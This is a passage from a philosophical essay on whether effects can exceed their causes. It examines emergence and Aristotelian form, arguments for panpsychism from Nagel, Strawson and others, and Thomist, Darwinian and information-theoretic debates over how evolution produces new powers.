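Wilson objects that the shape need not have a new power just because a physicist has to mention it along the way. This seems right, because the distances between three atoms fix the shape of the triangle they form, so the arrangement of the atoms can do whatever the shape can. Yates accepts that we can deduce the shape from basic physics, so even if the shape had a power of its own, the molecule's uneven charge would still follow from its parts and their arrangement. Yates's example may count against Kim's principle, but it does not support the kind of emergence that the containment principle was meant to exclude.

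### Whether emergence is a causal relation

The containment principle is about what efficient causes give to their effects. When steam condenses, the efficient cause of the liquid is cooling, not the water molecules that make it up. An emergentist might therefore say that the principle does not apply to the relation between a base and what emerges from it.

This is correct for liquidity, but it helps less than it seems to. Something still had to bring the molecules together, which produced a liquid, and the strict version of the principle would require that cause to be liquid. Similarly, whatever forms a brain also produces the mind that the brain constitutes, so the strict version would require that cause to have a mind.

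On the standard view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a strongly emergent property does not consist in anything about the parts, so the base does not make it up. The encyclopedia interprets Broad's trans-ordinal laws as stating that the base and the property always occur together, but not that one causes the other. If the base neither makes up nor produces the property, the containment principle does not apply to their relation. But then either the property has no efficient cause, or its cause is whatever produced the base, and the principle applies to that cause.

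Timothy O'Connor, a present-day emergentist, holds that the relation between the base and the emergent feature is causal. He reasons that if emergent features are basic, their regular appearance in the right conditions should have a causal explanation. He thinks the base at one moment helps to cause the emergent feature that appears later, and earlier emergent features help to cause later ones. Two people could therefore have the same brain state now but different states of mind, because their earlier states of mind differed. This resembles Udbhaṭa's view that thinking acts back on the body, and a defender of containment can raise the same objection to both, that the first emergent feature had no earlier one among its causes.

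Mill's heteropathic laws were also causal, but Kim denied that emergence could be causal. His denial was part of an argument that emergent properties cause nothing. Suppose a brain state suffices for a pain, and the pain suffices for a cry. Then the brain state suffices for the cry, and the pain seems unnecessary. An emergentist might answer that the brain state causes the pain, which causes the cry. Kim rejected this answer because he held that the brain state does not cause the pain.

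In an earlier paper, *Emergence, Downwards Causation and the Completeness of Physics*, Yates describes, without endorsing, a form of emergentism on which it does. On this view, the brain state causes the pain at the same instant, and together they cause the cry. Yates calls a cause complete if it supplies all the powers needed for the effect. The brain state is a sufficient cause of the cry but not a complete one, because the pain supplies some of the powers. Similarly, the first domino in a row can be sufficient to make the third fall, but it does so by knocking over the second, so the second is still needed.

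This is a good answer to Kim, but it makes strong emergence conflict directly with every version of the containment principle except the broad one. If the base causes the pain but has neither the pain's power nor anything greater, a cause has given what it lacked. Emergentists who deny that the base causes the pain avoid this direct conflict, but they need another answer to Kim.

### A new form in the whole

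Followers of Aristotle explain the new power differently, by appealing to form, which makes matter a thing of a certain kind. In *Emergence, Causal Powers, and Aristotelianism in Metaphysics*, Stump interprets form in Aquinas as a thing's organisation, including how its parts act on one another. Aquinas's example is the syllable "BA", which is more than its letters because they remain when separated and the syllable does not.

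An axe head stays the same metal when someone fits it to a handle. When atoms form a water molecule, by contrast, they share electrons and their organisation changes. On Stump's reading of Aquinas, a single new form replaces the forms of the elements and gives the molecule its power to bond with other water molecules. The atoms have this power only as organised in the molecule, so whether it comes from the parts depends on how we describe them.

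Wilson's base includes the arrangement of the parts as well as the parts themselves, so the Aristotelian account is so far hard to distinguish from weak emergence. Stump sees a further difference, because on Aquinas's account a particle may move as it does through the power of the whole molecule rather than the powers of its particles. Hydrogen bonds do not seem to require this, since the calculation of the molecule's uneven charge used only the charges in its bonds and the angle between them. Stump aims to compare Aquinas's account with others, not to prove it.

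*Emergence and Downward Causation Reconsidered* (Tabaczek, 2016) argues more directly that emergence needs such forms. Tabaczek objects to defining emergent things by their new properties, as many emergentists do, because a property must belong to something. In his view, water is wet because it is a new kind of thing, and its wetness is only a sign of this. For processes such as an eddy in a stream, he proposes a lesser kind of form that organises the water without making it a new substance.

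If the form accounts for the power, the containment principle applies to whatever produced the form. Tabaczek follows Aquinas in holding that a cause draws a form out of matter, which already has it potentially, rather than adding it from outside. A block of marble likewise has a statue potentially, but Aristotle held that something actual is needed to make the potential actual. When a spark turns hydrogen and oxygen into water, neither the spark nor the gases actually had the form of water beforehand, so the strict version fails here as well.

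The graded version may fail too. In a passage that Tabaczek quotes, Aquinas places compounds above elements, plants above compounds, and animals above plants. On this finer scale, even water ranks above the gases and the spark that produced it. Aquinas could cite the heavenly bodies as the higher cause. His present-day followers must either find another higher cause for every chemical reaction of this kind or give up ranking compounds above elements.

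## From the principle to panpsychism

Aquinas's followers infer a higher cause that already has what matter lacks. Panpsychists instead reason that if nothing mindless can give rise to a mind, the matter that gave rise to minds was never entirely mindless. The best-known modern arguments for panpsychism, by Thomas Nagel and Galen Strawson, both rely on a premise that rules out emergence, so how much these arguments prove depends on what that premise requires.

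### Nagel's four premises

Nagel's essay *Panpsychism*, published in 1979, argues from four premises:

1. Material composition: living things, including people, consist entirely of matter.
2. Non-reduction: mental states such as pain are not physical properties of an organism, and its physical properties alone do not imply them.
3. Realism: mental states are still properties of the organism, since there is no soul for them to belong to.
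4. No emergence: every property of a complex thing, apart from its relations to other things, derives from the properties of its parts and their effects on each other when combined.

If all four are true, the matter in an organism must have nonphysical properties, and minds must follow from them when the matter comes together in the right way. Nagel extends this conclusion to all matter, because any matter could become part of an organism. Matter from another galaxy could nourish grass, a cow could eat the grass, and a pregnant woman could drink the cow's milk, and some of that matter could then become part of her child's brain.

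This extension goes slightly too far. It shows that one carbon atom will do as well as another, but not that everything inside an atom contributes to the mind. Lewtas (2017) notes in *Building minds* that a panpsychist could hold that quarks are conscious and electrons are not.

Premise 4 plays the role of the containment principle. It resembles Clarke's claim about parts but is weaker, because Nagel requires only that a whole's properties derive from its parts. A diamond's crystal structure, for example, derives from its atoms, though none of them is a crystal.

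Nagel supports premise 4 with the view that true causes make their effects happen. For example, given what heat and water are, water at normal pressure can't be heated past a certain point without boiling. Touching a hot pan causes pain, so something must make the pain happen too. Yet nothing in a physical description of the brain seems to do so, and Nagel infers that the description leaves something out.

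Nagel allows that the missing properties may not be mental. On his definition, a property is physical only if scientists could discover it by trying to explain physical phenomena alone. A single set of basic properties might underlie both mind and matter. Scientists would then have to study both to discover those properties, which would be neither mental nor physical. Nagel says the resulting view "could still be called panpsychism", though this stretches the word. Double (1983), in *Nagel's Argument That Mental Properties Are Nonphysical*, objects that properties underlying both might well be physical. The disagreement is partly about the word "physical", because Nagel would not call a property physical if we needed evidence about minds to discover it, even if it also explained why electrons have charge.

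Nagel also sees the danger of triviality. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power explains nothing. He answers that the properties he infers are different, because they would imply mental states without mental states implying them. This is not enough, because an emergentist could say that every atom has the power to help produce pain when it belongs to a suitable brain. If that power counts as a property from which pain derives, premise 4 excludes nothing, just like the broad version of the containment principle. As with the match head, Nagel needs a property that we could describe without mentioning what it leads to.

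He was not very confident in his conclusion. He added panpsychism to a list of "hopelessly unacceptable solutions" to the mind-body problem, and thought realism might be his weakest premise.

### Strawson on brute emergence

Strawson (2006), in *Realistic Monism*, begins with physicalism, the view that everything concrete is physical. Since nothing is more certain than that experience exists, he says, a physicalist must accept that experience is physical too. Most physicalists also assume that matter is, in its basic nature, wholly without experience. Strawson argues that they can't have it both ways:

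1. Experience exists, and it consists of nothing but physical stuff arranged as it is in a brain.
2. If the basic constituents of matter have no experience, then experience emerges from something wholly non-experiential.
3. Whenever one thing emerges from another, something about the basis accounts for what emerges.
4. Nothing about a wholly non-experiential basis could account for experience.
5. So at least some basic constituents of matter have experience.

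Emergence is brute if nothing about the basis accounts for what emerges, and step 3 says that there is no such thing.

Strawson contrasts experience with liquidity, which is just a matter of how molecules move past each other. His other example is a thin layer of oil that forms hexagonal cells of moving fluid when heated evenly from below. In both cases, shapes, sizes, masses, charges and motions are enough to describe both the parts and what emerges from them. Strawson calls these notions "conceptually homogeneous", and compares the emergence of liquidity to getting a cricket team from eleven things that are not cricket teams. He thinks that no rearrangement of shapes and charges could explain experience, because experience does not belong to this family of notions.

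A common objection is that people once said life, too, could not come from matter that lacked it. Strawson replies that life does reduce to physics and chemistry if we leave out experience. If a machine copied a child atom by atom, scientists could explain how the copy grew and digested its food, but not what it felt. The reply is good because growth and digestion are things that bodies do, and we can see how moving parts might do them.

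Strawson's argument for step 3 is less successful. He says that brute emergence would be a miracle each time it happened. Since it is also supposed to happen regularly, it would be a lawlike miracle, which he considers a contradiction because miracles break the laws of nature. But on Broad's view, a law of nature links brain and experience, so an experience that obeyed it would break no law. Strawson also fears that if emergence can be brute, anything is possible, even physical objects emerging from abstract ones such as numbers. That does not follow, since a law that ties pain to one type of brain state does not enable numbers to produce anything.

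Strawson is willing to grant that the basic constituents of matter have their basic properties for no reason. So he and Broad both accept some unexplained facts, but disagree about whether any unexplained facts concern complex things such as brains.

### Points without size and particles without mass

Strawson thinks that getting experience from the non-experiential is as absurd as getting extended things from mathematical points with no size. He imagines a theorist who says that the basic constituents of matter are such points, and that they make up extended things when they stand in the right relations. Strawson finds this absurd because there is no room at a point for anything to exist.

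In *Mind under matter*, Coleman adds the example of mass, asking how any number of things without mass could make up an object that has it. He concludes that some properties must be present "all the way down" for large things to have them, and agrees with Strawson that consciousness is one of these.

Mass is a bad example, however. A photon, or particle of light, has no mass, but two photons together can have some. In the theory of relativity, the mass *m* of any system depends on its total energy *E* and total momentum *p*, where *c* is the speed of light:

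*m*²*c*⁴ = *E*² − *p*²*c*²

For a single photon, *E* = *pc*, so *m* = 0. Two photons that move in opposite directions, each with energy *e*, have a total energy of 2*e* and a total momentum of zero, so the pair has a mass of 2*e*/*c*². For the same reason, a box with mirrored walls is very slightly heavier when it contains light. A whole can therefore have mass even though none of its parts does.

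Coleman could answer that his example concerned points of space-time, which may have no energy either, and that it is hard to see how such points could make up anything heavy. He may be right about that, but his general claim about mass is false. The photons' mass is not mysterious, because it follows from other properties they have.

It is less clear whether extension can emerge from things that lack it. Two points a metre apart span a metre although neither has any length, so an object might owe its size to the distances between its parts. Strawson can reply that the points must already lie in an extended space. He therefore offers a more extreme example, in which space itself emerges from things that are not spatial. He rejects this too, but admits that he is relying on intuition and that some physicists take the idea seriously. He adds that if it proved possible, that would only show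 that space was the wrong analogy for experience. But the comparison can't do much to support his view if it could never count against it.

### Having the property or explaining it

The pair of photons helps to separate two principles on which an argument for panpsychism could rest:

- Possession: the basis must already have the kind of property that emerges.
- Intelligibility: the basis must have features from which the emergent property follows.

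Intelligibility requires only that the features of the parts explain the property of the whole, whether or not the parts have that property themselves. Photons have no mass and water molecules are not liquid, but their other features explain why a system of photons can have mass and why water can be liquid. A defender of possession could say that energy and mass are properties of the same kind, but would then face Clarke's problem of saying what counts as a kind. Possession also does not guarantee intelligibility, since particles might have experiences that do not explain ours.

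Possession leads directly to panpsychism, but photons and liquids are evidence against Possession as a general rule. Intelligibility is more plausible, but it implies only that matter has some feature from which experience follows. Daniel Stoljar expects this feature to be non-mental and as yet undiscovered, according to Coleman's later paper *The Real Combination Problem*. Nagel's essay allows for a similar possibility.

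Getting from intelligibility to panpsychism requires the further premise that nothing wholly non-experiential could make experience intelligible, which is step 4 of Strawson's argument. Strawson considers the suggestion that matter is "proto-experiential", meaning that it has no experience itself but is suited to making up things that have it. He replies that matter could be suited to this only if it were already experiential in some way. He acknowledges that this is an intuition he does not argue for.

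Bruentrup supports the intuition with an argument from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg about cellular automata, such as the Game of Life. Every fact about an automaton is about how its cells relate to each other and change. What a pain feels like is not wholly a matter of relations, so no such facts could entail it. If physics describes the world as a vast automaton, the facts of physics do not entail pain either. Bruentrup infers that the cells of the real world must have inner natures that are mental or something like it. The argument is a good reason to doubt that relations alone could produce experience, but it does not show what the inner natures are like, and they could be of a kind nobody has thought of.

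Coleman tries to rule that out by arguing that the idea of a thing's being some way in itself, and not merely in relation to other things, is the same as the idea of a conscious quality. Asking what a basic particle is like in itself would then be asking what it is like in the sense that philosophers use for consciousness. Coleman considers the objection that people can also ask what an ice rink is like and want to know only whether it is slippery. He replies that in everyday thought we place the red we experience on the surface of the apple. But people who think this way do not suppose that an apple feels anything, so the objection stands.

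Lewtas argues that a gap apparently separates consciousness from anything non-conscious, including a hidden non-physical basis. This would be more convincing if we could examine the hidden basis. Chemists in 1800 did not know about electrons, and could not say whether something undiscovered could explain why atoms form compounds.

Strawson also has an argument for panpsychism that does not depend on ruling out emergence. Following the physicist Arthur Eddington, he says that physics describes only the structure of matter and its effects on instruments, not its inner nature. The brain is the only piece of matter we know from the inside, and it has experience. So it is simpler to suppose that other matter is similar than to invent a second, wholly non-experiential nature for which there is no evidence. This argument makes panpsychism more respectable than it first sounds. But a brain is a very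 unusual piece of matter, so it is a poor basis for conclusions about other matter, such as a cloud of hydrogen.

### Emergence by law

In *Mind -- dust or magic?*, Van Cleve (1990) responded to Nagel's argument by defending emergence. He took an emergent property to be, roughly, one that follows from the properties of the parts by the laws of nature, but not by logic alone.

Nagel says that if mental states emerged by irreducible laws, they would in a sense have no causal explanation. An emergentist can reply that the brain state does make the pain happen, given the laws of nature. Nagel would say that such a law only states which brain states go with which feelings, whereas the nature of water explains why it boils. But the explanation of boiling also relies on facts that are not explained further, such as the fact that opposite charges attract. Nagel holds that attracting and repelling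 belong to the nature of charge, and the emergentist can hold that producing pain belongs to the nature of certain brain states.

The two cases still differ in a way that favours Nagel, because the laws of charge are simple and apply everywhere, while a law about pain would apply only to very complicated things. In a 2012 passage quoted in Closer to Truth's *Nagel's Mind and Cosmos*, Nagel objects to laws of emergence that "come into operation only late in the game". A law about brains could have held from the beginning with nothing to apply to, so the timing is not a serious problem. The complexity does count against such laws, though it doesn't make them impossible, and panpsychists have a similar problem if they need special laws for combining small minds into large ones.

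Critics also object that our failure to conceive how experience could emerge does not show that it can't. Strawson answers that his claim is not about human understanding. If emergence were brute, he says, even God would find no reason for it in the nature of things. But that only defines brute emergence. His evidence that any emergence of experience from non-experiential matter would have to be brute is that we can't imagine another way for it to happen.

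Strawson's use of Eddington makes this problem worse. He says we know too little about the inner nature of matter to rule out that it has experience. The same ignorance makes it hard to rule out a non-experiential inner nature that explains experience. Strawson could answer that he only needs to know that such a nature is wholly non-experiential. But we can seldom tell what a thing can make up if we know only what it is not. For example, we could not tell whether water molecules can make up a liquid if we knew only that the molecules themselves are wholly non-liquid.

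### Many small subjects

Even if particles have experiences, panpsychists must still explain how these add up to a person's experience, which is called the combination problem. In William James's classic example from 1890, twelve people each think hard about one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together they stand, nobody is thinking the whole sentence. Clarke had made a similar point when he said that a brain with conscious parts would be a crowd.

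*Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe* (2025) repeats David Chalmers's division of the problem into three parts. The first concerns subjects, the beings that have experiences, and how a single large one could form from many small ones. The second concerns qualities, and how the experiences of particles could yield both the smell of coffee and the colour blue. The third concerns structure, such as how things in a visual scene appear to the left or right of each other.

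The problem about subjects is the most damaging. In *The Real Combination Problem*, Coleman argues that subjects cannot combine, so panpsychists must give up either the small subjects or their hope of explaining the large ones. He would give up the small subjects. He proposes that particles have qualities of the kind we meet in experience, but that nobody experiences them until the particles form something like a brain. It is hard to see how a quality of pain could exist without anyone feeling it. The proposal also brings back the difficulty that panpsychism was meant to remove, because subjects must again arise from things that are not subjects.

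Bruentrup is more willing to accept emergence. He observes that we can conceive of a world with all the same small minds as ours but no large ones, which suggests that large minds are strongly emergent. He defends this type of panpsychism partly because he thinks that people could not really act if their particles caused all of their behavior. He can say that this emergence is less drastic than the ordinary kind, because mind comes from mind rather than from something entirely different.

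This position keeps possession and gives up intelligibility, which is the reverse of what Nagel's argument requires. Strawson objected to brute emergence because nothing in the basis accounts for what emerges, and that is equally true here, although the step from small minds to a large one may well be shorter than the step from no mind to some. Someone who accepts one basic law that produces new subjects has little reason to call another such law impossible. *Subjectivity Emergence in Panpsychism* reports Coleman's view that a panpsychist who resorts to emergence loses the advantage over ordinary physicalism.

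Philip Goff tries to limit how much has to emerge. In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, he suggests that a new subject is strongly emergent but that the character of its experiences follows from the particles' experiences. Less would then depend on basic laws, although the existence of each new subject still would.

Lewtas rejects all emergence and compares the making of a mind to cooking. A cook turns ingredients into a meal that is nothing over and above them, and small minds might likewise turn into a large one instead of surviving as its parts. The total amount of consciousness would stay the same. As evidence, Lewtas cites split-brain patients, who sometimes behave as if they had two minds after surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of their brains. If a mind can divide in this way, perhaps two minds can also merge. However, researchers disagree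 about how many minds these patients have, and even a clear case of two halves joining would tell us little about particles. To explain how consciousness could be conserved under an anaesthetic, a panpsychist can say that the patient's awareness breaks up into the faint experiences of particles, much as a ball's motion turns into heat when it hits the ground. But nobody can measure these experiences as physicists can measure the heat.

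A more radical suggestion comes from quantum mechanics. *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025) appeals to entangled particles, which have properties together that they do not have separately. Measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives either "up" or "down". Physicists can prepare a pair of electrons whose results are always opposite when both are measured along the same direction. They can also prepare a different pair whose results are opposite along the vertical but identical along any horizontal direction. Taken alone, each electron in either pair behaves the same way, giving "up" half the time along every direction, so the difference between the pairs is not a difference in any single electron.

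Entanglement does affect Nagel's fourth premise. If "the properties of its parts" means the properties each part has by itself, the premise is false even in physics. Nagel could revise it to include the joint state of the parts. Entanglement would then be no exception, because the ordinary equations of quantum mechanics predict how it arises. But entanglement gives the panpsychist no special advantage. It shows that wholes can have physical properties of their own, but it doesn't show that many subjects can become one. An emergentist could just as well say that experience belongs only to the whole.

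Recent work has not settled the combination problem. Schreick (2025), in *Combination and Confusion*, defends the view that small subjects combine to form people, while *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) judges the problem at least as intractable as the one panpsychism was supposed to solve. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes cosmopsychism as a way to avoid combining minds, since it starts with a conscious universe and treats each person's mind as a division of it. But cosmopsychists have to explain how one mind could divide into many that cannot feel each other's pain, and a basic law that divided minds would be as brute as one that combined them.

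## Whether evolution gives living things what their causes lacked

The first living things on earth were single cells that presumably felt nothing and certainly could not reason. Their descendants include dogs, which feel, and people, who also reason. If no effect ranks above its cause, it is hard to see how this could have happened without help from some other cause.

According to Boulter, the principle seems to imply that either the great transitions in the history of life never happened, or God raised creatures above their natural capacity at each one, as a "gift from above". Boulter argues that we can avoid both options. *Can the Aristotelian-Thomistic School of Thought Embrace the Evolutionary View of Reality* (Cambridge University Press, 2023) lists the principle as one of several obstacles, along with the role of chance and the blurred boundaries between species.

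### The dispute among Thomists

Thomists, the followers of Aquinas, disagree about whether the principle rules out evolution. Michał Chaberek, a Polish Dominican friar, thinks Aquinas's metaphysics excludes it even if God guides the process. His *Classical Metaphysics and Theistic Evolution* (2019) gives five reasons. The most direct is that "no being can convey more act than it possesses", a line Public Discourse quotes from an earlier book of his. "Act" here means roughly what a thing actually is and can do, so animals could not pass on powers they lack. He told an interviewer in *Fr. Michael Chaberek, OP* (Hammond and Chaberek, 2025) that he wants Catholics to instead accept intelligent design and progressive creation, the view that God directly made new kinds of living things at different times.

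Nicanor Austriaco, a Dominican who leads a project called Thomistic Evolution, replied in the Public Discourse essay with the example of snakes, which evolved from lizards. A snake is roughly a lizard with a longer body, no legs, and fused, transparent eyelids. A typical lizard has about 65 vertebrae, and a typical snake has more than 300. Biologists have found mutations that could explain some of these differences, including one that could account for the python's missing hind legs. Austriaco argues that if two lizards could never produce a snake because snakes have features that lizards lack, then hydrogen and oxygen could never make water.

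The comparison with chemistry shows that Chaberek's objection would also rule out ordinary chemical reactions. But Austriaco suggests that angels or God supply whatever the gases and the lizards lack, rather than concluding that lower things can produce higher ones unaided. This saves the principle by adding an unseen cause, as Descartes did when he answered the objection about flies. The evolution of snakes from lizards is also a poor test of the principle, because both animals are on the same level in Aquinas's ranking by life, sensation and understanding.

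Polis (2021), in *Metaphysics and Evolution*, makes a similar point about ranks. In one scheme that Chaberek cites, nature has only four species in the philosophical sense: the inorganic, plants, animals and human beings. The evolution of whales or horses then produces no new species in this sense. Leaving human beings aside, the only difficult step is from a common ancestor to plants and animals.

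Polis accepts that an effect cannot exceed the power of its causes, but thinks we must learn from experience what those powers are. Chaberek answers that nobody has seen reptiles turn into birds. Polis counts fossils and genetic similarities as evidence too, and includes radiation, chemicals, predators and the laws of nature among an animal's causes, along with its parents, because they also affect what its descendants become. This is a sensible way to find out what causes can do, but it reduces the principle to its trivial broad version.

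Chaberek makes a different argument in *The Metaphysical Problem for Theistic Evolution*. An accidental change alters a thing without changing its kind, as when a man loses weight. A substantial change replaces one kind of thing with another, as when the man dies and leaves a corpse. Mutations seem to be accidental changes, and Chaberek holds that these can never add up to a substantial one. Austriaco's counterexample is a hunger striker who loses weight until he dies. Polis answers more simply that no lizard ever turns into a snake. Each offspring is a new animal, so a line of descent is a succession of animals, not one animal that changes. This answer defeats the argument as Chaberek states it, though he can still ask what gave the first snake its form.

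Carl traces Aquinas's insistence on parents of the same species to Aristotle's biology, in which nature aims at a copy of the father and any difference departs from that aim. Carl adds that sexual reproduction, as we now understand it, normally mixes the parents' traits, which leaves more room for new kinds. Carl also finds it ironic that some Thomists have God insert a new form whenever chance has prepared suitable matter, since Aristotle and Aquinas were arguing against Plato that natural causes are enough to produce living things.

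Tabaczek takes a middle position. In *Evolution and Creation*, a reply to Chaberek, he assigns evolutionary change to God's government of the world rather than to creation. Thomistica's *One Long Argument*, a review of his 2024 book, describes his idea of a "causal matrix", in which many natural causes and chance events together produce a new species while God works through them. Tabaczek is certainly right to look beyond the parents for the causes of a new species. But if God is part of every total cause, any change would satisfy the graded version of the principle, including a frog giving birth to a horse.

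### The human intellect

Chaberek's opponents make an exception for human beings. Aquinas held that the human soul can exist without a body, so no bodily process can produce it and God must create each one. Polis thinks evolution could have produced an ancestor with a purely material form, after which God gave its descendants intellect and will. According to Thomistica, Tabaczek similarly holds that the ancestors of the first human being only prepared the matter. He rejects the suggestion that God put a human soul into an adult animal that was already biologically human.

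Neither side believes that matter alone produced the human mind, so the dispute is narrower than it first appears. Both sides reject that view because they think the intellect is immaterial. That claim is separate from the containment principle and needs its own defence.

These Thomists also disagree with the panpsychists about which part of the mind could not have come from something that lacked it. Aquinas accepted that the sun's heat could produce animals that feel, and his followers think reason could not have come from creatures that only feel. Strawson thinks feeling could not have come from matter that lacked it. Both sides find their claim obvious, but their disagreement is a reason to be cautious about how obvious it is.

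### How selection works without foresight

The Thomists mostly argue about whether living things could acquire new powers by natural means. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed in 1858 that they do so by natural selection, which needs three conditions:

- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Inheritance: offspring tend to resemble their parents in these differences.
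- Differential survival: some variants leave more surviving offspring than others.

When all three hold, the more successful variants become more common, and later variations start from them. Small improvements can then accumulate over many generations, although nothing in the process aims at the result. Selection depends only on how existing organisms fare compared with each other.

The eye is the classic example. In 1994 the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger modelled its evolution from a flat patch of light-sensitive cells. They changed one measurement at a time by one per cent, and required every change to make the image sharper. The patch sank into a cup, the opening narrowed and a lens formed. This took 1,829 steps, which they estimated would need fewer than 400,000 generations even with weak selection. The model does not cover the origin of the light-sensitive cells or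 the nerves that use the image, but it shows how an organ can come to look designed without a designer's foresight.

Pruss (2006) explains in *How not to reconcile evolution and creation* why probability matters in evolutionary explanations. An extremely improbable set of mutations could give an unintelligent animal an intelligent offspring in a single generation, but a biologist who proposed this would impress nobody. Darwin's achievement was to show how millions of years and millions of organisms could make such results reasonably likely.

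Eyes evolved from eyeless ancestors, which refutes the strict version of the principle. The graded version is harder to test this way, since an animal with a sharper eye need not belong to a higher rank. Selection also doesn't explain everything about minds. It can explain why animals that avoid injury outlived those that did not, and perhaps why some of them could plan ahead, but it can only preserve what a variation already does. If an arrangement of nerve cells feels pain, selection may explain why that arrangement became common, but not why it feels anything at all.

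### Ignorance in the place of wisdom

In 1868 Robert MacKenzie Beverley complained that Darwin's theory made "Absolute Ignorance" the maker of living things. He wrote that the theory's basic principle was that one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how, and he accused Darwin of a "strange inversion of reasoning" for putting ignorance in the place of wisdom.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett quoted this passage in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and later works because he thought Beverley had described the theory accurately. He thought the idea Beverley found absurd was Darwin's great discovery. On the older view, which Dennett called the "trickle-down theory of creation", potters make pots and no pot ever makes a potter. Evolution, he argued, produces "competence without comprehension". Termites, for example, build ventilated mounds without understanding ventilation.

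Beverley's wording also contains a mistake like Locke's about "nothing". It treats ignorance as a maker, but ignorance is only the absence of knowledge and can't make anything. On Darwin's theory, the causes are reproduction, mutation, and the conditions in which organisms live and die. These causes lack knowledge but have many other powers. Calling them ignorance doesn't show that those powers could never produce a well-adapted body, which is what Beverley needed to show.

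In *Evolutionary Causation*, McGinn agrees with Dennett about the facts but finds them more surprising. Evolution has no mind, purpose, foresight or morality, yet it has produced creatures that have all of these, some of whom deplore its cruelty. McGinn distinguishes this creative kind of causation from the conservative kind, in which the effect only develops what was already there, as when gravity pulls gas together into stars. Divine creation would be conservative, because God already has the traits that creatures have. McGinn thinks this is why creation seemed so natural and why nobody thought of Darwin's simple theory for so long.

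The historical suggestion is plausible but overstated. *What Would Thomas Aquinas Say about Intelligent Design?* (George, 2013) recounts an ancient forerunner of natural selection, a view of Empedocles that Aristotle discussed. Empedocles held that teeth and other parts arose without purpose, some happened to be useful, and the animals that had them survived. Aristotle and Aquinas objected that nature produces useful parts such as feet too regularly for chance to explain. Their objection concerned regularity, not whether a cause must resemble its effect. Empedocles' account lacked the gradual accumulation of inherited differences, which explains the regularity.

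Foresight, considered as an ability, may follow from how nerve cells work together, which would make it weakly emergent, but experience is harder to explain this way. McGinn acknowledges this by assuming, without argument, that such traits exist and do not reduce to properties of their causes.

McGinn adds that embryos develop in the same surprising way, since a mindless egg becomes a creature with a mind. A defender of containment will reply that the egg came from parents with minds, but a hen's mind does nothing to assemble her chick's brain, and the egg can hatch in an incubator with no hen nearby. If containment requires only that some ancestor had a mind, it explains little about how minds form, and the first mind had no such ancestor.

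### A sentence in a few dozen generations

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated the power of accumulation with a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters, counting spaces. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, the number of possible strings is

27²⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁴⁰

A monkey typing whole strings at random would almost certainly never produce the line. Dawkins's program began with a random string, made many copies with occasional errors, and chose the copy most like the target as the parent of the next generation. In three runs it reached the line after 43, 64 and 41 generations.

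A simplified version shows why it is so fast. Suppose a computer changes one randomly chosen character at a time and keeps the change only if the new character is right. When *w* characters are still wrong, each try has a *w*/28 chance of picking one of them and then a 1/26 chance of correcting it. Starting with about 27 wrong characters, the computer needs roughly 2,800 tries on average to correct them all. It keeps each correct character, so it never has to get all 28 right at once.

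The obvious objection is that Dawkins put the finished line into the program from the beginning, as its target, so the program could even illustrate the containment principle. Dawkins himself called the model "misleading in important ways", since evolution has no distant target. The model does show, as he intended, that cumulative selection is vastly faster than starting afresh each time, but it doesn't show that a process without a target can produce something new.

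Later simulations come closer. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues reported experiments with Avida, a program in which small pieces of computer code copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. The researchers rewarded code that performed logical operations, without specifying the sequence of instructions. The most complex operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded simpler ones, but in none of 50 when they rewarded it alone. Useful intermediate stages were therefore essential, as Darwin had supposed. A critic can still say that the researchers supplied these stages by choosing the rewards.

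The same issue affects calculations about real molecules. George cites a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁹⁰ of getting the right DNA sequence for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. The mathematician William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, infers a designer from such numbers. George objects that DNA may not be like a shuffled pack of cards, since mutations occur more often at some places than at others. That is true, but such a bias would hardly produce haemoglobin by itself. More importantly, the figure describes a single blind draw, whereas selection can build on simpler proteins that already do something useful.

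### Active information

Dembski's later work tries to measure the help that a process like Dawkins's receives. In 2009 Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks defined active information as

log₂(*q*/*p*)

where *p* is the chance that a blind search succeeds and *q* is the chance that the assisted search succeeds. Suppose that a lock has ten switches and opens at only one of their 1,024 settings. One blind try succeeds with probability *p* = 1/1024. If a friend reveals the correct positions of seven switches, only eight settings remain, so *q* = 1/8. The active information is log₂(1024/8) = log₂ 128 = 7 bits, one for each switch. For Dawkins's program, which is almost certain to reach its line, it is about 133 bits.

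The definition is harmless and can be useful for comparing searches. Dembski goes further and concludes that unguided processes cannot create such information. In *The Law of Conservation of Information* (2025), his most recent statement of the argument, he holds that natural processes only redistribute existing information. This is a mathematical form of containment that replaces degrees of perfection with amounts of information.

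Part of the background is a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Let *f* be a rule that gives every candidate a score, such as a fitness for every possible genome. Let *d* be the list of scores that a search finds in *m* tries. Then for any two search methods *a*₁ and *a*₂ that never try the same candidate twice,

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

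where the sum runs over every possible *f*. Averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores, no method does better than any other, including blind search.

The result depends on that average, which gives equal weight to every rule, however chaotic. For example, if four genomes in a row can each have high or low fitness, there are 16 possible rules for assigning fitness. If genome 2 has high fitness, eight of those rules remain. Genome 3, its neighbour, has high fitness in four of the eight, and genome 4, which is farther away, also has high fitness in four. Finding one fit genome therefore gives no reason to search near it rather than farther away.

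### Where the structure comes from

Real organisms don't live in an average of all possible worlds. The mathematician Olle Häggström pointed out in 2007 that if fitness varied as chaotically as it does in most of those worlds, changing one letter of an animal's DNA would be as drastic as replacing all of it at random. But most children carry dozens of new mutations and are healthy. The population geneticist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English argued in 2015 that ordinary physics makes fitness vary more smoothly, because most things interact weakly with things far away. Wolpert objected that the theorem also assumes a fixed scoring rule, whereas species keep changing the conditions in which other species evolve.

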